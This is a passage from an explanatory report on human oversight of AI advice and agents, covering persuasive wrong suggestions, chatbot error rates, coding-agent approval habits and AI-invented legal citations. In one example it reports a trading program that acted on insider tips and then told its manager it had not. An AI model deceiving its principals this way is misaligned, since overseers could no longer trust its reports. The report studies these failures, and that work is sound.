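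Shi and colleagues found that people often missed the right answer when Sonnet listed it but preferred a wrong one. Among people who chose one of Sonnet's suggestions in these cases, only 11% picked the right one when judging deception, and 16% when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They could not see which suggestion Sonnet preferred, so the reasons it gave had probably persuaded them.

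In one case, a trading program bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. According to the reference answer, this message was not deceptive. All three people without help agreed, but all three with Sonnet's suggestions wrongly called it deceptive. Those with help were less confident on average.

Splitting up a question can also lead people to wrong answers even when the model's own answer is correct. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three people given the item saw only its smaller questions and some of its answers to them. Each person started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and named a different wrong director.

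The size of these effects is uncertain. The records do not show whether the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answers the models gave alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two sets of items, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. This may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on one of the two, a set of factual questions. The researchers also chose tasks on which models often fail, so the balance of gains and losses would differ for a more accurate model. Still, the same pattern appeared with both models, and for individuals as well as groups of three.

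The researchers also tested whether software could use confidence to choose between the human answer and the model's. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or a person without help had given it would have been correct on 78% of items. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and answer source, even the best selection rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A mark based on this confidence would therefore flag some errors but miss many others, and would also flag a good deal of correct output.

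### Forming a judgment before seeing the advice

People might resist wrong advice better if they made up their own minds first. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, stated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the altered scores.

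The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the altered score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four, the largest error possible on this scale. The researchers kept only errors that a person could verify from the video, so experts may catch a smaller share of errors that require other knowledge.

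Dong and colleagues note that the experts often recognised a bad score without revising their own. The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This need not be a failure, because an expert who had already given a sensible score could reject the AI's score by keeping their own.

The AI's unaltered scores seem to have helped. The experts' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But no group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. One researcher had also used the AI's comments when setting the reference scores, and the improvement was smaller with references that did not use them. The clearest benefit was in a single case, when the AI pointed out that a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of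 cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed.

These experts had their own scores to compare with the AI's, unlike the people who saw suggestions from Sonnet or Gemini before answering. Having their own scores may have made errors easier to notice, but the two studies used very different people and tasks. To show whether the order matters, an experiment would have to vary only whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice.

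An expert's objection can also mark a score for a second reviewer to check. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores in this comparison, so about 59% of the objections were justified. If only 2% of the AI's scores were wrong and the experts reacted in the same way, about 8% of their objections would be justified. The second reviewer would have to examine about 12 objections to find one error.

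## Predicting where a language model will fail

A user who knew which questions a chatbot tends to get wrong could check those answers and accept the rest, without marks or an assistant. Players of the inspection game learned such a pattern, but they had to consider only a few features of coloured shapes. People ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything, so they have far more to learn, and published error rates are of limited help.

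### Error rates in late 2026

In recent tests, chatbots failed between 5% and 57% of the time. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes how two organisations tested them on the US midterm elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of the answers from eight models. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were inaccurate or out of date. Anthropic's Claude failed on these questions one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

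In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) reports the highest figure, with major models failing to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a test of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test in late 2026, answered 68% correctly.

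The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, describes three sets of test prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The company chose prompts that models were likely to get wrong, and warns that the results do not show how often ChatGPT errs in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same warning about a test that used only flagged conversations.

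The tests also measure different things. On AA-Omniscience, a model can decline to answer, so the 32% of questions that Claude Fable 5.1 did not get right were not all errors. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index on which zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, and this model scored 46. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54. It got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1, but by the same calculation it got at most 14% wrong.

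The error rate per claim also differs from the error rate per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart, comes closer to everyday use than the tests above. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of factual claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. GPT-5's responses averaged about 7.5 claims. If the errors had fallen on claims at random, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one error, so many of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

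### Ten errors in 500 questions

Users cannot tell from an overall error rate whether the errors fall on a few kinds of question or on many. Suppose someone asks a model 500 questions, 25 each of 20 kinds such as recipes, tax rules and spreadsheet formulas, and the model gets ten (2%) wrong. The table compares a model whose errors all fall on one kind with a model that has a 2% chance of failing on each question.

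| | All errors in one kind | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 25 questions of an affected kind | 10 | 0.5 on average |
| Chance of seeing that kind fail at least twice, if the user notices every error | 100% | 9% |
| The same chance, if the user notices a third of the errors | 90% | 1% |
| Errors avoided by no longer using the model for that kind | 10 | 0.5 on average |

The first model fails on 40% of one kind of question, a higher failure rate than that of the worst letter in the pen experiments. Those questions make up a twentieth of the model's uses, and its user can avoid every error by not asking them. The user of the second model can't avoid many errors by giving up any one kind of question.

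That user may also see a pattern where none exists. The model has only a 9% chance of failing twice on a given kind of question, but with 20 kinds, there is an 84% chance that it will fail twice on at least one. Someone who notices two wrong answers about tax may conclude that the model is bad at tax and stop asking about it, although the model is no worse at tax than at anything else.

Real errors probably lie between these extremes, and they don't necessarily follow the user's categories. For example, a model might fail whenever a question requires comparing dates, whether the subject is tax or football. Its errors would look random to a user who sorts questions by subject.

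### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every kind of question, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call how people make this guess the human generalisation function. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

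For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for software to predict, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Some guesses were reasonable but wrong. People who saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but it got the sum wrong. Llama-2 also tracked the positions of players in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

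Users can get more wrong answers from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic, which it always gets right. But a user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

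To test this with real models, the researchers scored how well people's predicted expectations matched each model's answers. The researchers also varied how sure a user would want to be before using the model. A user who wants to be 99% sure treats trusting a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as missing a right one. The table shows three of the eight models, ordered from weakest to strongest. Higher scores are better.

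| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. This is probably because a stronger model gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident that it will get the next one right, even when it won't.

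The best and worst scores at 99% differ by only 0.013, and the researchers estimated them from 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking may be due to chance. The score also doesn't account for how often a model errs. At 99%, it depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. Scores near 0.38 mean that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. If one model errs on 20% of questions and another on 60%, equal overconfidence about their errors does much less harm with the first. The study therefore shows that people could not foresee a strong model's errors any better than a weak model's, but it doesn't show that they would be worse off with the strong one.

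### Easy questions that models get wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer easy questions reliably, as people might expect. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person was to fail on it, and they gave each item to the models in 15 wordings.

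The models made more errors on items that people find harder, so difficulty is a useful guide. But with few exceptions, they made some errors at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Small differences in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but gets "3913 + 92 =" right.

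The models' failures had also changed. Early models often gave no usable answer, which anyone would notice. Later ones nearly always answered, and many of their answers were plausible but wrong. They did not decline more often as questions became harder. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

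These results describe models released up to 2023, and the study excluded models that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques. Newer models are much more accurate, and some avoid more of the wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), even the best models in November 2025 had an index only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later the highest index was 54.

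However, chatbots can answer even easy questions correctly on some days and wrongly on others. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. But on some days, several chatbots said that England had last won a major football trophy in 2022, and on others they correctly gave the women's victory in 2025. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. The chatbots sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

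When a model answers the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, the user cannot draw an error boundary between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. A single correct answer is then weak evidence that the model will get that question right again, and even weaker evidence about other questions. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) found the same problem in a different task, running twelve models three times each. Several models that were flawless in one run failed completely in another.

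Users may still learn some rough rules. Many of the errors Full Fact found concerned facts that had recently changed, and chatbots in the election tests did worst on voting procedures, which have deadlines and differ between states. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores overall, with errors concentrated in questions about changing scientific knowledge and calculations of probability. Before asking a question, users can decide to check any answer that depends on something that may have changed lately. This rule would miss many errors, and users must realise that a fact may have changed. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin, 2026) still lists helping users to recognise riskier kinds of content as a subject for future research.

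Asking a second chatbot may not reveal the difficult cases either, because different models in the genetics test gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Users also can't count on a model to flag the questions it will get wrong. In a study described in The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, models, including GPT-5, were barely better than chance at predicting which exam questions they would fail.

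### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested why people wrongly predict where an AI will fail. They attribute the mistakes to people judging an AI as they would a person. People expect an AI that can solve hard equations to be able to add, and one that can't add to fail at equations.

One study used 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, but participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They raised their expectations more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, though this second effect was smaller.

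This way of judging would have partly worked on the tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, where difficulty for people predicted the models' errors. It misleads users on tasks like these problems, where the two are unrelated, and users rarely know which kind of task they have.

In a second experiment, 117 participants had 60 rounds to learn when to assign a problem to a person and when to assign it to the AI. Each problem was blue or green. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both colours, while people succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones. After each choice, participants saw whether it had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

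The best choice was to use people for blue and the AI for green. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and a typing effect, 55% of participants chose this and 34% used the AI for everything. When they presented the AI as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used the AI for everything. The researchers conclude that human-like features encourage people to judge an AI as they would a person.

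Chance could also explain some of the mistakes. If a participant split the 30 blue problems evenly between people and the AI, people would solve 11.7 on average and the AI 9.9, but the AI would do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by luck. The mistake also did little harm, since using the AI for everything would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. Luck cannot explain the difference between the two presentations, though. And the participants had more help than a chatbot user gets, because the colours sorted the problems for them.

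In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they were not, and they never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses.

People also react to how strange an error looks. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable error than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger errors, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. Few then used the chatbot: roughly 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second. The chatbot was usually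 right, so a few odd failures may have put people off a useful tool.

### Bidding for a diagram tool

If failures on easy tasks damage trust so much, people should pay less for a tool that fails on them. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

Participants first watched ten demonstrations, each showing a sketch, the instructions someone had written and the diagram the tool produced. They earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams (three boxes in a row) or on the most complex ones (seven boxes and a fork or similar complication). To help people see the pattern, the demonstrations ran roughly from easy to hard or from hard to easy, and ended with a summary of the results.

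Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the tool. With this method, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the attempt is worth. Participants did not see their results until the end, so they could learn only from the demonstrations.

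The table shows the average bids. The third column gives the chance of success at which each bid would break even, and the last column gives the bid that would break even if the tool succeeded as often as it did in the demonstrations.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Chance of success implied | Bid matching the tool's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
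| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

More errors lowered bids only slightly. The tool's success rate was 40 percentage points lower with five errors than with one, which should have lowered bids by 20 cents, but they fell by only 6 cents. All the bids were also below the value suggested by the demonstrations, and the gap was largest after a single error. This looks like underreliance, but participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions or disliked the risk of losing money.

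The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. With this many participants, an effect of more than about 4 cents is unlikely. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones, which fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found about beliefs. An exploratory analysis suggests that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

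Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. A pattern of errors is aligned if it fits what the user already expects, for example because the tool fails on tasks that people find hard. It is clear if the user is certain where the tool works. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it is good at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, yet people know what to use it for. In the experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams was as easy to see as a pattern of failing on complex ones. Participants may have cared little that the first pattern was odd, because both were clear.

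This explanation is appealing but untested, because the experiment did not vary how clear the error pattern was. The researchers leave that to later work, in which errors might depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as an unusual character in a label, or occur at random. They expect such unclear patterns to reduce use more than odd ones do. The planned comparisons also concerned average bids, so they do not test whether people worked around the fault by bidding less for the kind of diagram that had failed.

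Participants also saw every error plainly, because they could compare the result with the intended sketch. To chatbot users who miss most of the errors, the tool seems to work almost every time, so they may use it more, rather than less as Anthis and colleagues predict.

### When the model changes

What users learn about a model may soon be out of date. OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT in May, June and August 2026, and the June version lasted about six weeks. Someone who asked it ten questions a day would have asked about 430 and, at an error rate of 2%, received about nine wrong answers. If those errors were spread across many kinds of question, the user could not have learned much about where the model failed before it was replaced.

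A model can change while the name users see stays the same. After the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT was a newer version than GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Subscribers could also choose how much effort ChatGPT put into an answer, and a setting like this can change the error rate without any update.

Most of these changes are improvements. On all three of OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than the model it replaced. After an improvement like this, a user who still avoids questions the old model often got wrong only misses some correct answers. New errors on questions where users have learned to trust the model would be worse, as in the example of the updated inspection adviser.

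OpenAI's test on flagged conversations can hardly detect new errors. The company checks whether a new model makes any error in these conversations and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. An earlier model had already failed in all of them, so the test mainly measures which old errors are gone. To find new ones, developers would also have to test questions that the previous model got right.

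A chatbot's answers can also change when the web pages it draws on change. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors* reports that, before the midterms, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated a false accusation against a Texas candidate. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the chatbots cited the fact-checkers instead. Someone who tested them only after that would have missed the error, which occurred while the story was new and voters were most likely to ask about it.

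## Long use at work: coding agents and court filings

People who use a language model at work for months have far more chances to learn where it fails than participants in an experiment do. But outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many errors the model made, and researchers have to infer how people respond to errors from records such as clicks, undone changes and judges' reprimands. Some of the largest collections of these records come from programmers who use coding agents, which write and run software largely on their own, and from court cases in which people filed invented citations.

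### From approving each step to stepping in

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission by default before actions such as running a command, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes logs from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

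Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise the agent. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt when it goes wrong. This would be a sensible adaptation, and both figures are consistent with it. But the study plots the two rates separately, so it doesn't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Comparing the same users' sessions with and without automatic approval would be a better test.

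Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because users already had enough help to go on alone. Because the interruption rate is measured per turn, it can rise even if users don't watch more closely. If experienced users hand over longer jobs, each turn gives them more time to interrupt.

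### Other reasons for approving more

Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives evidence of complacency. It reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with an automated check by default on several subscription plans, so the February figures describe an older way of working.

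The 97% figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. If reading a command takes ten seconds and catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each catch saves two hours, then by the rule for checking, reading commands saves time overall only when more than about one in 580 is harmful. Moray's objection to the word "complacency" applies here too. The experiment with the testers is better evidence because it shows how many dangerous commands got through, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached 50 prompts most often, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people used them badly.

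Better models could also explain the rise in automatic approval, because people reached their 750th session with newer models than they had started with. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic doubts that better models are the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45, instead of jumping with each release. But people may take months to try a new model on bigger jobs, so steady growth is weak evidence against this explanation.

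Anthropic suspects that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input and have too many steps to approve one by one. Easier tasks would explain why these users approve more actions automatically, but not why they interrupt more often. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

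The rise could occur even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval has risen from 20% to 40% because more of the careful users left. The users at that end of Anthropic's curve were unusual, since they needed about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 in the five months between the sign-up date and publication. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise is a change of habit.

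Some of it probably is, if only because new users start with a setting that many come to find tedious. But if people who click through prompts stop as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they lose little protection by turning the prompts off. Their protection then depends on whether they notice trouble while the agent runs, and Anthropic's data do not include the errors that nobody interrupted.

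### Twice the code, no more reversals

Programmers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when they review the finished code. A colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

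The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and even fell slightly across the company. Meanwhile people reviewed less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The company's total output had roughly tripled, so these shares don't show how much the numbers changed. For every 100 pull requests it produced earlier, it later produced 310. The number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

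Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more code, rather than cut back because they trusted AI or had learned which code was safe. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

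Other companies show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. It reports that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI, and to 46% for other pull requests.

The flat share of reversals is good news, but it is an incomplete measure of missed errors, because somebody has to notice an error before undoing it. Roughly, the share of changes that developers later reverse is

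e × n × r,

where e is the share of changes that contain an error, n the noticeability of those errors after the code goes in, and r the share of noticed errors that developers deal with by reversing the change. Suppose that e is 10%, n is 60% and r is 20%, which gives 1.2%. If e rises to 15% and n falls to 40%, the result is still 1.2%. But the number of unnoticed errors rises from 4 to 9 per 100 changes, and with three times as many changes, the company accumulates seven times as many. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could equally show an improvement. The share of reversals cannot distinguish the two.

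Developers also often repair an error with a new change instead of undoing the old one, which lowers r. Using a fitted model, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count. In a separate check, developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin, which suggests that they were busier overall.

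The study also would not capture a fault that takes half a year to surface, because most of the AI-written code dates from the study's last months. He and his colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent such decisions. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern false citations, and some record only a warning.

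The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. About three fifths of the American entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 4 entries involving American lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

One of those lawyers represented the defendant in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion of 5 February 2026 describes a brief he filed in June 2025 as "peppered with false citations". Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Failla ordered him to explain himself, and his reply contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed another brief that cited one more nonexistent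 case. Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

By his own account, he had AI review the brief three times but never looked up the citations himself.

### Why people file them unchecked

Checking whether a case exists takes about a minute in a legal database. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to a low of 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 60 citations has a 52% chance of containing at least one error at the 1.23% rate and a 98% chance at the 6.57% rate.

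If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a one-minute look-up costs $5. At an error rate of 1.23%, finding one false citation takes 81 look-ups and costs about $407. At 6.57%, it costs $76. Among American lawyers in the database who had to pay anything, the median payment is $3,000, by Vaquill's count. Looking up every case therefore saves money if a false citation has more than a 14% chance of bringing such a penalty, or 3% at the higher error rate. Nobody knows the real chance. A lawyer who expects opponents and judges not to look might skip the check out of self-interest, but that ignores the harm that exposure would do to the client and to the lawyer's career.

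Lawyers who file invented citations have probably misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepted it. An invented citation is hard to notice because it has the same format as a real one and, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP, no lawyer knows every case. A lawyer who has never looked up a chatbot's citations has never found a fake one, and will put the error rate near zero. Lawyers also tell judges that they lacked the time to check, according to Liu and colleagues. People without a lawyer often don't know that chatbots invent cases, and they lack access to commercial databases.

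Even lawyers who know about the errors may rely on AI to correct them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original.

Software can help find faulty citations, but it does not replace looking them up. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the faulty citations, but its combined score implies that only about 40% of the citations it flagged were faulty. Demir gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings the citation stood for. When the right ruling was missing, the models picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, although they could answer "none".

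In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real case for a point it does not support. A quick check that the case exists won't catch this error. A lawyer has to read the case, which may take an hour instead of a minute.

### What sanctions and new rules have changed

Penalties have grown. In 2023 the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case of this kind, had to pay $5,000. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports an order for $109,700 against a lawyer in Oregon. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients there for two years, as Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) describes. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI. Its bar association has proposed requiring lawyers to verify every authority they cite, and a proposal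 in Texas would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are genuine.

Some courts also require lawyers to label anything they produce with AI. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist quoted by KIOS, expects such labels to become useless once AI is part of all office software, because every document will carry one.

The number of cases kept rising. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and cited Charlotin's list. The list is not enough to tell whether lawyers are learning, because it contains only errors that somebody caught, and nobody counts the filings prepared with AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that judges do not mention every false citation they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, where Charlotin can't easily find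 them.

The table shows how opposite changes in behaviour could produce the same rise in entries. All the figures are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones for American lawyers.

| | 2025 | 2026, if lawyers improve | 2026, if lawyers get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.75% | 3.6% |
| Share of those that reach the list | 10% | 12% | 10% |
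| Entries on the list | 200 | 360 | 360 |

In the middle column, lawyers have cut their error rate by more than half, but the list still grows by 80% because more of them use AI and judges have become more watchful. Sanctions may also lengthen the list by prompting opponents to look for errors. The list could grow even if every lawyer who was caught immediately started checking, as long as new users kept making the same mistake. *Flycatcher* shows that at least one lawyer did not learn from a warning, but we can't tell from it how many did, because a lawyer who starts checking adds no entry to the list.

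To measure adaptation, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. The sample should include years before chatbots, because Liu and colleagues' software also found mistakes in briefs from that time.

### Who finds the error and who pays for it

Programmers get faster and more frequent feedback than lawyers do. If an agent's code doesn't run, the programmer sees that within minutes and can try again many times a day. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise for this reason, and expects people to hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer who files an invented citation learns of the mistake only if somebody looks the citation up. In *Flycatcher*, eight months passed between the first brief and the judgment, and another eight before the order to pay.

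But quick feedback covers only errors that stop the program or fail a test. A security hole or a wrong calculation in a rarely used function may stay hidden for as long as a false citation, and finding it requires reading the code. False citations are easier to check for, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists, while no single look-up can show that a piece of code is free of hidden errors.

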